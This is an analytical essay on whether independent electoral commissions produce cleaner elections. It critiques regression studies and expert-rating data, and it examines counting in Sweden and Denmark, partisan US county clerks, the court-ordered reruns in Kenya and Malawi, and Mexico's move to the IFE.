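The article describes the fall from 72% to 32% as a decrease of over 76%, but it is 40 percentage points, or about 56%. The starting figures are also uncertain, since few democracies can have a commission with no capacity. Above the low end of each scale, the margins of error for democracies and other regimes overlap.

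One reason for the contrast in violence may be that fewer people fight over an election when everyone already knows who will win. The definition of democracy here is minimal, so the democracies include countries with fragile institutions and fiercely contested elections, where a missing voter list can easily start a riot.

Other evidence suggests that capacity matters in its own right. Birch and Van Ham found that capacity improved integrity even after they accounted for autonomy. In *The Causes and Consequences of Electoral Administrative Reform in Africa*, Kerr (2013) found that in African elections from 1990 to 2008, commissions with more autonomy and capacity in practice left fewer opportunities for fraud and had fewer procedural irregularities. In surveys around the Nigerian elections of 2007 and 2011, people who rated the commission higher on autonomy and capacity also viewed the election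 more favorably, even after accounting for their party preferences and the irregularities they had experienced.

Britain's local authorities run elections under broadly similar rules, so comparing them is a way to look at resources separately. Langford and colleagues cite Clark's finding that better-funded registration offices consistently outperformed poorer ones. They also cite James and Jervier, who found that English and Welsh authorities did less to engage voters after budget cuts following the 2008 financial crisis, and that turnout then fell.

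All of these relationships could run partly in the opposite direction. Langford and colleagues raise the possibility that stable democracies build capable, autonomous commissions, rather than the reverse. A government facing widespread violence may also have little money or attention to spare for its commission.

### Why a free press can lower trust

Kerr and Lührmann (2016), in *Public Trust in Elections*, asked whether voters notice a commission's independence. They combined two international surveys in which people rated how often votes in their country's elections are counted fairly, from 1 (not at all often) to 4 (very often). The data covered 59,904 people and 47 elections. Average ratings ranged from 2.1 in Nigeria to 3.8 in Germany.

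Each additional point of autonomy on V-Dem's five-level scale, from 0 to 4, was associated with 0.33 points more trust. Supporting the winning side made a similar difference of 0.30 points. People in the same country also agreed more about the vote count when their commission was more autonomous. Birch's earlier study found lower confidence under formally independent commissions. The two results are compatible if voters judge commissions by their conduct and know little about the statutes.

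Trust in the count was lower where the press was freer. Kerr and Lührmann measured press freedom with a V-Dem rating, from 0 to 3, of how many major newspapers and broadcasters routinely criticise the government. Each extra point on that rating was associated with 0.43 points less trust.

Most people never watch votes being counted and depend on the news to learn about fraud. Where the government controls the media, they will hear few reports of ballot stuffing and few of the opposition's complaints. Rwandans rated their vote counts 3.1 on average, well above the 2.6 in Mexico, although Kerr and Lührmann mention Rwanda as a country where blatant manipulation caused no public outcry. Some respondents may also have been afraid to tell an interviewer what they thought. High trust is therefore weak evidence of clean elections in a country where the government controls the media.

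A government that makes its electoral commission independent and frees its press at the same time may see trust stagnate or fall, because newspapers will start reporting faults they once had to ignore.

Kerr and Lührmann also expected autonomy to raise trust mainly where the press was free enough to report on it. They estimate that each additional point of autonomy added about 0.17 points of trust under the least critical press in the sample and about 0.42 under the most critical. They treat this difference as support for the idea, but it was not statistically significant, and with only 47 elections it could easily be chance. The main findings for autonomy and the press are firmer, since they held when the researchers dropped each election in turn.

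### Experts who rate both cause and effect

In the study by Birch and Van Ham, V-Dem's experts rated both the commission and the problems at the election. An expert who believes that an election was stolen will probably mark down the commission that announced the result, even without direct evidence that the government gave it orders. The two ratings would then be correlated because both reflect the same impression. In a hypothetical case where that impression accounted for 30% of the variation in each rating, and the rest was unrelated, the ratings would correlate at 0.3 even if neither of the things being rated affected the other.

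Fixed effects remove a rater's lasting harshness towards a country, but not a bias that comes from a single election. V-Dem typically has five or more experts rate each question, and strongly advises in its codebook against relying on ratings from three or fewer. Averaging the ratings reduces the effect of one expert's bias but does little about a bias the experts share, for instance because they have all read the same observers' report.

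About half of the variation in V-Dem's autonomy ratings is not shared with the other components of its clean elections index. V-Dem (2026) reports this unshared portion as a uniqueness score, which is 0.48 for autonomy and 0.53 for capacity, compared with 0.30 for the overall judgement of whether an election was free and fair. Some of the unshared variation in autonomy is real information about commissions and some is error, and the score cannot be used to separate the two.

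The other problem is that the indices overlap. One of the five parts of V-Dem's electoral democracy index is the clean elections index, which includes the autonomy rating. Researchers who use the democracy index to control for the general level of democracy therefore also remove part of what they are trying to measure.

The same overlap can make one trend look like two separate findings. Latinoamérica21's *Voting is no longer enough* reports that the clean elections index is falling in more than twenty countries and that electoral commissions in 25 have lost a significant amount of independence from the executive. Because the index includes commission independence, some of its fall reflects that loss.

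The main studies handle these problems in different ways:

| Study | Source of the outcome | Allowance for the level of democracy | Follows countries over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birch and Van Ham | V-Dem experts | Only through ratings of the press, courts and civic groups | Yes |
| Langford and colleagues | A separate elections dataset | A yes-or-no measure from another source | Yes, in an extra check |
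| Kerr and Lührmann | Voters | Freedom House and Polity scores, in extra checks | No |
| Nascimento | PEI experts | V-Dem's electoral democracy index | No |

Langford and colleagues found less concern about fairness where commissions are autonomous. This finding deserves extra weight because they avoided both kinds of circularity, although a yes-or-no record of concern is a crude measure. The survey evidence also helps because voters did not rate the commissions, but voters and experts may still have reacted to the same scandals.

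### A mislabelled table

In Nascimento's study, the same people are less likely to have rated both cause and effect, because the election scores come from PEI. But the study controls for V-Dem's democracy index, and because of an error in the published table, readers can't tell how much this affects the results.

The study's second regression uses formal rules, democracy, national income and autonomy together to explain the PEI scores. If the rules work through autonomy, autonomy should raise the score.

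The coefficient of 6.04 that is missing from the table would mean about six more points out of 100 for each extra point of autonomy. The table can be repaired by correcting its row labels. The first regression is meant to explain autonomy, but the table shows an entry for autonomy and a blank for government control. Autonomy cannot explain itself, so the blank must belong to autonomy. Moving the autonomy label to the top and every other label down one row makes the first regression match the text and puts the variables in the same order as in the article's equation.

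The second regression then looks very different. An asterisk marks the statistically significant coefficients:

| Predictor of the PEI score | Coefficient as printed | Coefficient after realignment |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy in practice | 0.00005 | −2.32 |
| Government control | −2.32 | 5.15 |
| Supervision by parties | 5.15 | −4.71* |
| Security of tenure | −4.71* | −0.34 |
| Democracy index (0 to 1) | −0.34 | 71.51* |
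| National income per head | 71.51* | 0.00005 |

The printed coefficient for income implies that one extra dollar per head would raise a country's score by more than 71 points, which is impossible on a scale of 100. After realignment, that coefficient belongs to the democracy index, where it is plausible, since a country 0.1 higher on the index would score about seven points more. The text uses the printed coefficient for government control (−2.32) but the realigned one for party supervision (−4.71).

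On the realigned reading, autonomy has no significant effect. With a standard error of 1.86, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −6.0 to 1.3, which excludes the 6.04 in the text. The 6.04 may come from another version of the model, but there is no sign of one in the article. Nascimento also makes two smaller errors, reporting the degrees of freedom (150 and 151) as the sample sizes and listing regional controls that are inconsistent with the reported figures.

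The claim that formal rules affect elections through autonomy also fails. Party supervision is associated with autonomy 0.40 points lower, so a coefficient of 6.04 would mean that party supervision lowers an election's PEI score by about 2.4 points by weakening the commission (0.40 × 6.04). With the realigned coefficient, weakening the commission would instead raise the score by about 0.9 points, an estimate too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Party supervision is still associated with worse elections in this regression, but not through reduced autonomy, the route Nascimento proposes.

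Autonomy may still be important. The first regression explains 84% of the variation in autonomy, and the second includes all the same predictors. That leaves only 16% of the variation for estimating autonomy's own effect, so the standard error is about two and a half times as large as it would be if autonomy were unrelated to the other predictors (1 divided by the square root of 0.16). The democracy index also absorbs some of autonomy's effect.

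A better test would keep the PEI scores but replace the democracy index with measures that leave out the commission, such as V-Dem's separate indices of freedom of expression and association. PEI has rated several elections in many countries, so a researcher could also add country fixed effects to check whether elections improve when a country's commission becomes more independent.

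## How can elections be clean without an independent commission?

In Denmark, a ministry and the municipalities run elections that experts rate among the cleanest in the world. Similar arrangements are common in Europe. In a survey by James, Garnett and colleagues (2020), reported in *Building Better Elections*, 9 of the 26 European election authorities that answered (35%) classified themselves as part of a government department.

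Something other than a commission's independence must protect elections in these countries. It might be honest civil servants whose work many people can check, limits on what a partisan official can achieve, or courts that can throw out a bad result. The expert ratings in the previous section suggest that courts and the press can make up for a weak commission, but the ratings explain little about how they do so.

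### Two counts in Sweden

The Swedish government has a lot of formal influence over elections. According to ODIHR, the election-observation office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, the government appoints the director and board of the Swedish Election Authority, which has overall responsibility for elections. The 21 county administrative boards, which carry out the final count, are also state agencies.

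But Sweden's central authority cannot give orders to the county boards or the municipal election committees. When ODIHR visited in 2010, it found no hierarchy among the three, each of which had its own duties. ODIHR (2026) reports that the central authority still has no power to oversee the other two. Sweden has 290 municipal committees, chosen by elected local councils, and about 6,000 polling boards.

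The count in a parliamentary election runs as follows, according to the Swedish Election Authority's *Media information about following the vote count during the 2026 Swedish Elections* and its page on *Preliminary and final election results*:

1. When voting ends at 20:00, the officials at each polling station count the ballots, starting with the parliamentary ones, and report a preliminary result that night.
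2. On the following Wednesday and Thursday, the municipal committees count votes that could not be counted at the polling stations, such as late postal votes from abroad.
3. From the Monday after the election, the county boards count all the ballots again and decide which are valid.
4. About a week after the election, the Election Authority determines the parliamentary result.

Anyone who disputes the result can appeal to the Election Review Board, which has a judge as its chair and members elected by parliament. It can order a new vote. In 2011, voters in the municipality of Örebro and the region of Västra Götaland had to vote again because of errors in the local elections of 2010.

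A polling official who misreported the count or hid ballots would risk being caught, because other officials are at the same table, the public may watch, and county staff recount the same ballots within days. The gain would also be small. About 6.5 million people voted in 2022, or roughly 1,100 per polling station. Even if cheats could safely move 50 votes at each station, a party would need accomplices at about 1,300 stations to gain one percentage point nationally.

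A county official could alter the totals or reject valid ballots from an opponent's stronghold. But the preliminary figures for each polling station are public by then, so party workers can ask why a station's result has changed. Small changes might still pass as ordinary corrections. Above the counties, the Election Authority mostly adds up figures that others have already published, so a journalist could catch a false total by redoing the addition.

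The county boards look like the weakest point, since they answer to the government and decide which ballots are valid. A government that wanted to steal a close election would probably start with them. But it would have to corrupt several boards without any of their staff revealing it, and explain the gap between the two counts.

Neither count would reveal a fictitious voter. ODIHR (2026) notes that voter registration in Denmark is automatic and uses the population register, which municipalities update continuously. An official who wanted to add a fictitious voter would therefore have to create a false resident record, which would be harder to hide because the same records serve other public purposes.

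Dispersing control has drawbacks. Danish municipalities are mainly responsible for running elections, and the ministry advises them. Some of the people ODIHR interviewed in 2019 thought that stronger national oversight would make their work more consistent. ODIHR's *Denmark’s 2022 early general elections* points out that Denmark also has few rules for settling election disputes. The constitution lets parliament judge the validity of its own members' elections. A hostile majority could abuse that power, and Danish elections are clean partly because no majority has tried to.

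This doesn't prove that dispersed control makes elections clean. Sweden and Denmark also have independent courts, a free press and a long tradition of obeying the law, which could explain their clean elections. ODIHR's evidence is mostly that the people it interviewed trust the system. Dispersed control also doesn't seem to be enough by itself. States and localities run almost every part of elections in the United States, yet experts in a 2019 survey ranked it 31st of 34 wealthy countries for the impartiality of its election officials.

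### Partisan clerks in the United States

American election officials are often politicians. Thompson (2024) reports that nearly 2,900 counties run their own elections, and that in 84% of them the official in charge either wins the post in a partisan election or is given it by a partisan official. These officials, usually called clerks, register voters, choose polling places, buy equipment and decide whether to accept doubtful ballots.

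Comparing Democratic and Republican clerks directly would be misleading, because Democratic counties tend to elect Democratic clerks. Thompson gives an example from North Carolina in 1992, when Republicans controlled every county election board. Republican counties were more likely to have voting machines that made it easy to vote for one party in every race, which helps whichever party is locally stronger. Most boards had used the same machines since before 1984, when Democrats controlled them all, so what looked like deliberate bias probably wasn't.

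In *How Partisan Is Local Election Administration?*, Ferrer, Geyn and Thompson (2024) avoided this problem by comparing counties where a Democrat narrowly won the clerk's office with counties where a Republican did. A county that gave its Democratic candidate for clerk 50.5% of the vote should closely resemble one that gave its Democratic candidate 49.5%. If the next presidential election goes differently in the two counties, the clerk is probably the reason.

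Their model, known as a regression discontinuity design, is:

Democratic presidential vote = μ + τ × D + f(M) + error

D is 1 if the Democrat won the clerk's office and 0 if the Republican did. M is the Democrat's share of the two-party vote for clerk, minus one half. The curve f(M) accounts for the tendency of counties that vote for Democratic clerks to vote for Democratic presidential candidates too, and μ is a constant. τ is the jump in the presidential vote where the clerk's election is tied. To reduce random variation, they first predicted each county's presidential vote from its previous one, then analysed the difference between the prediction and the actual result.

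They collected 5,880 clerk elections held between 1998 and 2018 in 1,313 counties across 21 states. Only the closer contests enter the estimates, which are in percentage points:

| Clerk elections included | Number | Effect of a Democratic clerk on the Democratic vote | Standard error | Smallest effect the test would usually detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 4 points of 50% | 195 | −1.1 | 0.9 | 2.3 |
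| Within 8 points | 383 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Within 16 points | 696 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Within 9 points, with more weight on the closest (main estimate) | 408 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 1.7 |

"Usually" here means 80% of the time. None of the four estimates differs significantly from zero.

Ferrer and colleagues conclude that clerks give their party an advantage of less than 0.4 points. That figure describes the size of their estimates, and the true effect could be somewhat larger. The 95% confidence interval around the main estimate runs from about −1.4 to 1.4 points, so the study rules out an average bias much larger than 1.4 points. The estimate measures the difference between having a Democratic and a Republican clerk, so if both cheated equally, each could be adding about 0.7 points to their own side. Even that would matter in a very close state, such as Georgia in 2020, where the candidates finished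 about a quarter of a point apart.

Several other checks found no bias either. Turnout, the number of polling places, queuing times and the rate at which clerks removed voters from the rolls were almost the same under clerks of either party. The result was similar in the 14 states where one elected official does nearly all the election work, and in every presidential election from 2004 to 2020. A separate study that Thompson describes found that North Carolina's county boards moved the polling places of about 16% of their own party's voters and 15% of their opponents'.

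### Why clerks don't help their party more

Fear of losing the next election may explain the clerks' restraint. Ferrer and colleagues tested this in Indiana, where clerks may serve only two consecutive terms, by checking whether clerks helped their party more in their last term. They found no such increase, but the test covers only 75 terms in 66 counties and could easily have missed an effect of two points.

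Bias did not appear even in swing states or in counties large enough to tip the outcome. This counts against another possible explanation, that each clerk sees little point in cheating when the rest of the state will decide the result anyway.

Ferrer and colleagues favour two other explanations, though they could not test either conclusively. Clerks may agree with each other about how to run elections more than members of the public do, partly because the job attracts experienced administrators. They may also have little power to help their party. If a clerk closes a convenient polling place, many voters will find another way to vote, and those who give up may not all belong to the other party.

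Limits on clerks' powers would restrain even a fanatic who took the job, whereas agreement among clerks works only while the people in the job share it.

### State officials and the years since 2020

The study compares clerks who work under the same state laws, so it would not detect a biased state law or order that affected every county equally. It could also miss rare but serious cheating. If one clerk in fifty shifted the vote by ten points, the average effect would be only 0.2 points. The counties missing from the data tend to be in the South and to have larger Black and Hispanic populations, and discrimination there would be a particular worry.

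State officials have far more power than clerks. *Unilateral Election Administration* (Martin 2026) explains that one person, usually the secretary of state, is in charge of elections in about four-fifths of states. Brian Kemp held that post in Georgia in 2018 while running for governor. His office removed more than half a million people from the voter rolls as inactive or as having moved, and one investigation concluded that about 340,000 of them had not moved. The office also put 53,000 registrations on hold over small mismatches with other records. About 70% of those applicants were Black, compared with 32% of the state's citizens. Kemp won by about 55,000 votes, but nobody knows how many people the holds kept from voting, because the applicants could still vote if they showed suitable identification.

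In Tennessee, the secretary of state told local officials to reject applicants with felony convictions unless they could document that their voting rights had been restored. State law had already restored many of those people's rights automatically.

Martin picked these cases because something went wrong, so they don't show how often state officials misuse their powers. Election Reformers Network's *Key Election Oversight Bodies across the States* (2026) cites the group's 2020 analysis, which found that about 20% of elected chief election officers had lost lawsuits over official actions that seemed to favour their party. This is only a rough measure of misuse, and the effect of these actions on election results is unknown.

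Repeating the clerk study for state officials would be difficult. The main clerk estimate used 408 fairly close contests. Only 33 states choose their chief election officer in a partisan election, and with one contest every four years, they would produce about 165 contests in two decades, many of them not close.

The data on clerks are also dated, since the last clerk elections in the sample took place in 2018, before Donald Trump and his allies made false claims of fraud in the 2020 election central to Republican politics. A follow-up by Ferrer and Thompson examines whether turnover among local officials harms their performance, not whether they are biased. Turnover has been unusually high, but NPR (2025) reports that close to 60% of the replacements had already worked in elections.

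The best recent evidence on whether clerks still agree with one another comes from opinion surveys. *Ballots and Beliefs* (Manion, Kimball and colleagues, 2026) compares the views of local election officials and the public in 2020 and 2024. Republican officials had less confidence in the vote count than Democratic officials in both years, but the gap was much smaller than the one among voters. Both gaps were wider in 2024 than in 2020. On requiring photo identification, however, officials were as divided by party as the public.

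These findings fit the idea that professional experience moderates partisanship, and they suggest that this moderation may be weakening. They are not conclusive, because only 21% of the officials approached in 2024 responded, and about 30% of the officials in the two surveys would not give their party. Officials' opinions are also only an indirect guide to how they run elections.

Some local officials have openly tried to block results. Election Reformers Network cites more than 30 attempts to disrupt certification across eight states in 2020 and 2022. In Otero County, New Mexico, commissioners refused to certify a 2022 primary over unfounded fears about voting machines, until the state's supreme court ordered them to. After the November 2026 midterms, Republicans in six Colorado counties refused to sign the certification (Robinson, 2026, *Republicans In Colorado refuse to certify midterm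 results*). Their refusal made no difference because a county board needs only a majority of its members to sign.

In Lucas County, Ohio, that same autumn, staff rebuilding an election database set aside the results from 2,567 early ballots and forgot to put them back, in what appears to have been an honest mistake. The board certified a 40-vote Republican lead in a race for the state legislature. The narrow margin triggered an automatic recount, and workers preparing for it found the missing results, which put the Democrat ahead. The Associated Press reported in *U.S. election board in Ohio county with missing votes certifies updated results* (2026) that the paper ballots had been in secure storage all along. If the false lead had been larger, the mistake might have taken much longer to find.

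Martin argues that states should rely first on rules that prevent misconduct, such as requiring a court's approval before officials cancel many registrations at once, and use lawsuits only as a fallback. Voters often struggle to show they have the right to sue, and federal courts are reluctant to change election rules shortly before a vote. By the time a court rules, some people may already have lost their chance to vote. Judges in Kenya and Malawi went much further than American courts usually do.

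### Kenya, 2017

Kenya's constitution makes its electoral commission independent. The commission ran the presidential election of 8 August 2017 and three days later declared that President Uhuru Kenyatta had beaten Raila Odinga by 54% to 45%. International observers had been broadly positive about the voting, and several urged the losers to take any complaints to court. Odinga did so, and on 1 September the Supreme Court annulled the election by four votes to two, the first time an African court had overturned a president's victory.

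The case depended on the paperwork used to report the results. Officials at each of about 40,000 polling stations had to record the result on a form, have the parties' agents sign it, and send the figures with a scanned copy. Constituency officers then added up the forms, and the commission added up the constituency totals. The scans were a safeguard against anyone changing the numbers along the way.

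In *Odinga v Independent Electoral and Boundaries Commission* (2017), the court's majority found that the commission had announced the winner before it had received all the polling-station forms. The commission blamed poor mobile coverage at more than 11,000 stations, but the judges replied that it had known about the problem in advance and should have planned for it. A court-supervised inspection also found constituency forms without the expected watermarks, serial numbers or signatures.

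The judges had ordered the commission to let Odinga's experts examine its computer servers and logs. It did not fully comply, and the majority inferred that it had something to hide. They reasoned that the constitution requires elections to be verifiable, and that a serious breach is enough to annul one even without proof that the wrong candidate won. They found no misconduct by Kenyatta and did not say that Odinga had won.

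The two dissenting judges objected that nobody had shown that the errors changed the outcome. Their objection has merit, because a court that annuls elections over missing signatures gives every losing candidate a reason to sue. But the majority's rule has an advantage when the commission holds the evidence, because a commission could protect a false result by withholding its records if challengers had to prove that the result was wrong.

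The same commission organised the rerun, which took place on 26 October, within the constitutional limit of 60 days. Odinga withdrew, saying that the commission had not reformed. One commissioner fled to the United States and resigned, and the chair said publicly that he could not guarantee a credible election. On the evening of 24 October, gunmen shot the deputy chief justice's driver. The Supreme Court was due to hear a request to postpone the vote the next day, but too few judges turned up.

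Kenyatta won 98% of the vote in the rerun on a turnout of about 39%, half that of August, and officials could not open polling stations in several opposition counties. The court upheld this result. Its first ruling had exposed a badly run count but did not lead to a better election.

The longer-term effects were more encouraging. In 2022, the commission put scans of the polling-station forms online, so newspapers and parties could add up the results themselves. Odinga lost again and sued again, and this time the judges unanimously upheld the result.

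### Malawi, 2019 and 2020

Malawi held a presidential election on 21 May 2019. The electoral commission declared that President Peter Mutharika had won with 38.6% of the vote. Lazarus Chakwera was second with 35.4%, about 159,000 votes behind, and Saulos Chilima third with 20.2%.

Many of the result sheets looked as if someone had tampered with them. Officials had changed figures by hand, in some cases with correction fluid, and the press called the vote the "Tipp-Ex election". Chakwera and Chilima went to court, and protests continued for months. Five High Court judges, sitting as a constitutional court, heard evidence from August to December.

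On 3 February 2020, the judges unanimously annulled the election. In *Chilima and Chakwera v Mutharika and Electoral Commission* (2020), they found that the commission had accepted altered sheets, duplicates in place of originals, and sheets without the required signatures. It had also failed to deal properly with complaints before announcing the winner. The judges considered these faults so widespread and serious that nobody could trust the result. The Supreme Court of Appeal upheld their decision in May.

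Unlike the Kenyan court, the Malawian judges also changed how the next election would work. They allowed up to 150 days to prepare it and told parliament to examine whether the commissioners were competent. They also ruled that the constitution required a president to win more than half the vote. The commission's chair resigned, and a judge replaced her about two weeks before the rerun.

Chakwera won the new election on 23 June with about 59% of the vote. This does not prove that he really won in 2019, because Chilima had since joined him as his running mate, and the two had a combined 55.6% even on the disputed 2019 figures. The majority rule made an alliance the obvious strategy. The rerun does show that a court can give voters a fair second chance without waiting years to rebuild the commission. In 2025, Mutharika beat Chakwera, who conceded.

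The judges took considerable risks. They arrived under military guard to deliver the verdict, and a court later convicted a prominent banker of trying to bribe them. Shortly before the rerun, the government tried to send the chief justice on leave ahead of his retirement. Lawyers protested, and another judge blocked the move.

### When the protections fail together

All these countries kept evidence that the people in charge of the count could not easily destroy or rewrite. Swedish county boards recount the original ballots, Lucas County had its paper ballots in storage, and judges in Kenya and Malawi could inspect the polling-station forms. Rival parties had a reason to examine the evidence, and someone outside the original count had the power to correct the result.

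The presidents who lost in court also had to obey the rulings. Kenyatta called the judges crooks and threatened to deal with the court, but he accepted a rerun. Mutharika appealed, lost and eventually left office. If a president had ignored the judges, they would have had few options.

Courts can play the same role where a ministry oversees elections. In 2016, Austria's Constitutional Court annulled a presidential run-off because local officials had opened postal votes too early or without the required witnesses. The court found no sign of manipulation. The original winner, Alexander Van der Bellen, won the rerun by a larger margin.

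Countries should not rely on courts to overturn flawed elections. Annulments of national elections are well known partly because they are rare, and cases in which judges were intimidated are harder to study because they produce no famous judgment. A neutral civil service like Sweden's also takes a long time to develop, so a new democracy could not build one in time for an election two years away.

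The protections can also fail at the same time, because a government strong enough to subdue the courts can often subdue the press and the civil service too. If each of the three hypothetically failed in one election out of five, and the failures were unrelated, all three would fail together in 0.8% of elections (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But if half of each one's failures came from authoritarian governments suppressing all three together, at least 10% of elections would have no protection.

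This is a good argument for not relying on courts and officials alone, but it also applies to commissions, because a government that can pack a court can usually pack a commission. Adding a commission to the example would lower the 10% only if it could resist a government that had already defeated the other three. A commission's advantage for a new democracy is speed, since parliament can create one and give it legal protections in a single session if the governing party is willing to vote for it.

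## Why would a government accept an independent commission, and when does it take control back?

A governing party with enough votes to create a neutral commission could usually fill it with loyalists instead, and would benefit most from the bias. Most states have still adopted the independent model. Many of their commissions are independent only on paper and pose little risk to the government, so their existence is easy to explain. It is harder to explain why a ruling party would accept a commission that might one day announce its defeat.

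A governing party may accept an independent commission mainly for one of two reasons. It may want protection for when it loses office, or it may expect to win and need a result its opponents will accept. These explanations imply opposite expectations about the next election, so historical cases can help distinguish them. Mexico is a useful test because one party gave up control of elections and then lost office after 71 years in power. Another dominant party has since tried to shrink the commission.

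### Insurance against defeat

The legal scholar Tom Ginsburg made the insurance argument about constitutional courts in *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003), and it applies to commissions with little change. Whoever wins the next election inherits the commission, so a party that expects to lose would be leaving a biased one to its rivals.

In a simple model, a party expects to govern next term with probability p. It gains B from a biased commission if it governs and loses L if it is in opposition. Compared with a neutral commission, a biased one is worth pB − (1 − p)L to the party on average, so the party prefers neutrality when (1 − p)L is greater than pB. If L equals B, it prefers neutrality when p is below one half. If L is twice B, the threshold rises to two thirds.

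This table shows the average value of a biased commission to the party when B is 10 (all the numbers are invented):

| Chance of governing next term | L = 10 | L = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | −2 | −8 |
| 60% | +2 | −2 |
| 80% | +6 | +4 |

The party wants a neutral commission whenever the figure is negative. At 60%, whether it wants one depends on how much it fears being in opposition, which might be a great deal if it has jailed its opponents.

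The calculation treats p, the party's chance of winning, as fixed, but a biased commission raises it. Suppose a party has a 45% chance of winning under a neutral commission and a 70% chance under a biased one, with B at 10 and L at 20. Neutrality looks clearly better at 45%, but a party that keeps the biased commission has a 70% chance, so the commission is worth 7 − 6 = +1 to it, even before counting the value of winning. Insurance therefore appeals mainly to parties that expect to lose despite the bias.

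A neutral commission protects a party that loses power only if the commission survives the change of government. If the next government replaces the commissioners with its own, the party that appointed them gave up its advantage for nothing. When the commission has only a 50% chance of surviving, a party that loses twice as much as it gains would want neutrality only if its chance of keeping power, p, were below one half, instead of two thirds. This is one reason to put a commission in the constitution, where a simple majority cannot remove it.

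### Protest, and a ruler who expects to win

Beatriz Magaloni's *The Game of Electoral Fraud and the Ousting of Authoritarian Rule* (2010) models a ruler who can rig elections and has the army's support. The ruling party decides whether to cheat, and two opposition parties then decide in turn whether to accept the result or protest.

When everyone can see whether the election was clean, the ruler can often get away with fraud by buying off one of the two opposition parties, leaving the other to protest alone. The ruler might offer benefits such as cabinet posts or seats in the legislature. The ruler gains from fraud unless the extra seats are worth less than the lost support plus the burden of suppressing protest.

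If both opposition parties would join a revolt, however, the army might change sides, so a ruler unwilling to take that risk has to hold clean elections. Opposition parties can make the threat more believable by uniting behind one candidate beforehand. In Kenya, Daniel arap Moi won the presidency in 1992 and 1997 with 36% and 40% of the vote against divided opponents. They united in 2002, and his party lost and left office peacefully. Senegal's ruling party also lost and left peacefully in 2000, although the president had appointed the head of the body that observed the country's elections. In Magaloni's account, a united opposition can force a clean election without an independent commission.

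The commission becomes useful when voters cannot tell whether there was fraud. Some opposition supporters, whom Magaloni calls radicals, believe an election was clean only if both opposition parties accept it, while moderates believe it was stolen only if both protest. A party that protests alone wins over its rival's radicals but loses its own moderates. If radicals outnumber moderates overall, at least one party has a reason to protest even after an honest count.

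A ruler who can win honestly has trouble convincing the opposition that the election will be clean. Promising a clean election does not help, because a ruler planning fraud would promise the same. Handing the election to a commission that the government cannot control is more convincing, and it gives the opposition a reason to compete instead of protesting in the streets.

Magaloni therefore expects rulers to create independent commissions when they expect to win a clean election but their opponents could still harm them if they won. The commission must have real power and public respect, and the government and opposition must have equal representation on its board. The insurance argument, by contrast, applies to a party that fears losing.

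### Foreign pressure and imitation

Lenders, investors and foreign governments can also make a disputed election more damaging for a government. Magaloni cites research suggesting that this damage increased after the Cold War, especially for countries that depend heavily on the West. Governments can also imitate others. Once neighbours and international advisers treat a commission as normal, a government can adopt one without thinking much about losing or about protest. Oman, for instance, had no ruling party to protect from defeat when it switched to the independent model.

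These two explanations better explain why commissions have spread worldwide than why a commission would be truly independent. A foreign government can easily check that a commission exists, but finding out who influences the commissioners privately takes more effort. Magaloni argues that commissions will mostly be for show unless people inside the country can credibly threaten to rebel.

### Mexico, 1988 to 1996

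The Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) and its predecessors had governed Mexico since 1929 when the country held its 1988 presidential election. A body chaired by the interior secretary ran the count. Officials stopped releasing early returns on election night, blaming a computer failure, and later declared the PRI's Carlos Salinas the winner with just over half the vote. His main rival was Cuauhtémoc Cárdenas, a former PRI governor backed by the left.

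On election night, Cárdenas, the conservative National Action Party (PAN) and a smaller party jointly denounced the fraud. Magaloni gives two reasons why the PAN then dropped out of the protests. First, the party thought a confrontation was too dangerous. The outgoing president wrote in his memoirs that soldiers were waiting in the basements of buildings in central Mexico City. Second, the official results gave the PAN bargaining power. The PRI kept its majority in the lower house but lost the two-thirds it needed to change the constitution, so Salinas needed the PAN's votes for his market reforms. The PAN traded them for changes to electoral law. Most of its voters tolerated this because they disliked the left even more than they disliked the PRI.

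The conflict over Mexico's 1988 election continued as a dispute over electoral rules. Schedler (2002) describes this as a common pattern in which a manipulated election leads to repeated conflicts over how to run the next one, and parties compete for votes and better rules at the same time. Mexico created the Federal Electoral Institute (IFE) in 1990, but the interior secretary chaired its council.

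Two shocks in 1994 changed the government's position. The Zapatista guerrillas rose up in the southern state of Chiapas in January, and a gunman killed the PRI's presidential candidate, Luis Donaldo Colosio, in March. Salinas opened negotiations with the PAN and Cárdenas's new party, the PRD. The resulting reform gave six of the 11 votes on the IFE's council to citizens chosen with the agreement of the main parties. The interior secretary still chaired the council but could no longer control its decisions.

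Magaloni's conditions fit this case closely. Polls gave the PRI a large lead, so Salinas expected it to win without fraud, but Cárdenas's supporters had good reason to distrust the count and might have joined the rebellion. Salinas also had to reassure investors, who were already moving from peso government bonds to bonds linked to the dollar and had signalled that they would leave if violence spread. The PRI won by more than 20 points, and the election did not set off the revolt the party had feared.

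Magaloni dates the commission's independence to this reform. The more common date is 1996, when another reform removed the interior secretary from the council. From then on, the lower house chose the IFE's president and its eight other voting members by a two-thirds vote.

The insurance argument fits 1996 better. The peso had collapsed soon after the 1994 election, and in 1995 the PRI lost the governorship of Jalisco, one of the largest states. PRI leaders could reasonably doubt that they would keep the presidency in 2000. But the opposition was still demanding reform, and foreign lenders had just rescued the economy, so fear of losing was not the only pressure on them. The argument is difficult to test even in a well-studied country because nobody recorded how likely PRI leaders thought they were to win.

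### Changes of power and the dispute of 2006

The PRI lost its majority in the lower house in 1997, then lost the presidency to the PAN's Vicente Fox in 2000 and left office peacefully. Magaloni (2009), in *Electoral Fraud and the Game of Electoral Transitions*, treats the new electoral institutions as a key difference from 1988. By the time the PRI could see defeat coming, it did not have the votes to restore the old system by itself. A commission can therefore survive after the government's reasons for accepting it no longer hold. The commission also gave the PRI something like insurance, since the party could compete fairly in opposition and won the presidency back in 2012.

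The 2006 election went less smoothly. The PAN's Felipe Calderón beat the PRD's Andrés Manuel López Obrador by about 0.6 percentage points, or roughly 244,000 votes. López Obrador alleged fraud and demanded a full recount. His supporters blocked a main avenue in Mexico City for weeks. The electoral tribunal ordered a recount at about 9% of polling stations and upheld the result.

In Magaloni's theory, an opposition should stop disputing election results once a truly independent commission exists. The 2006 protests count against that prediction, though one of its conditions was missing, because the PRI and PAN had chosen the IFE's council in 2003 without the PRD's agreement. The PRD, which lost in 2006, therefore had little stake in the council. Congress responded in 2007 with a reform, supported by the PRD's legislators, that replaced the council in stages before its members' terms ended.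 This restored some of the PRD's confidence, but it also established that politicians could remove commissioners after a disputed result.

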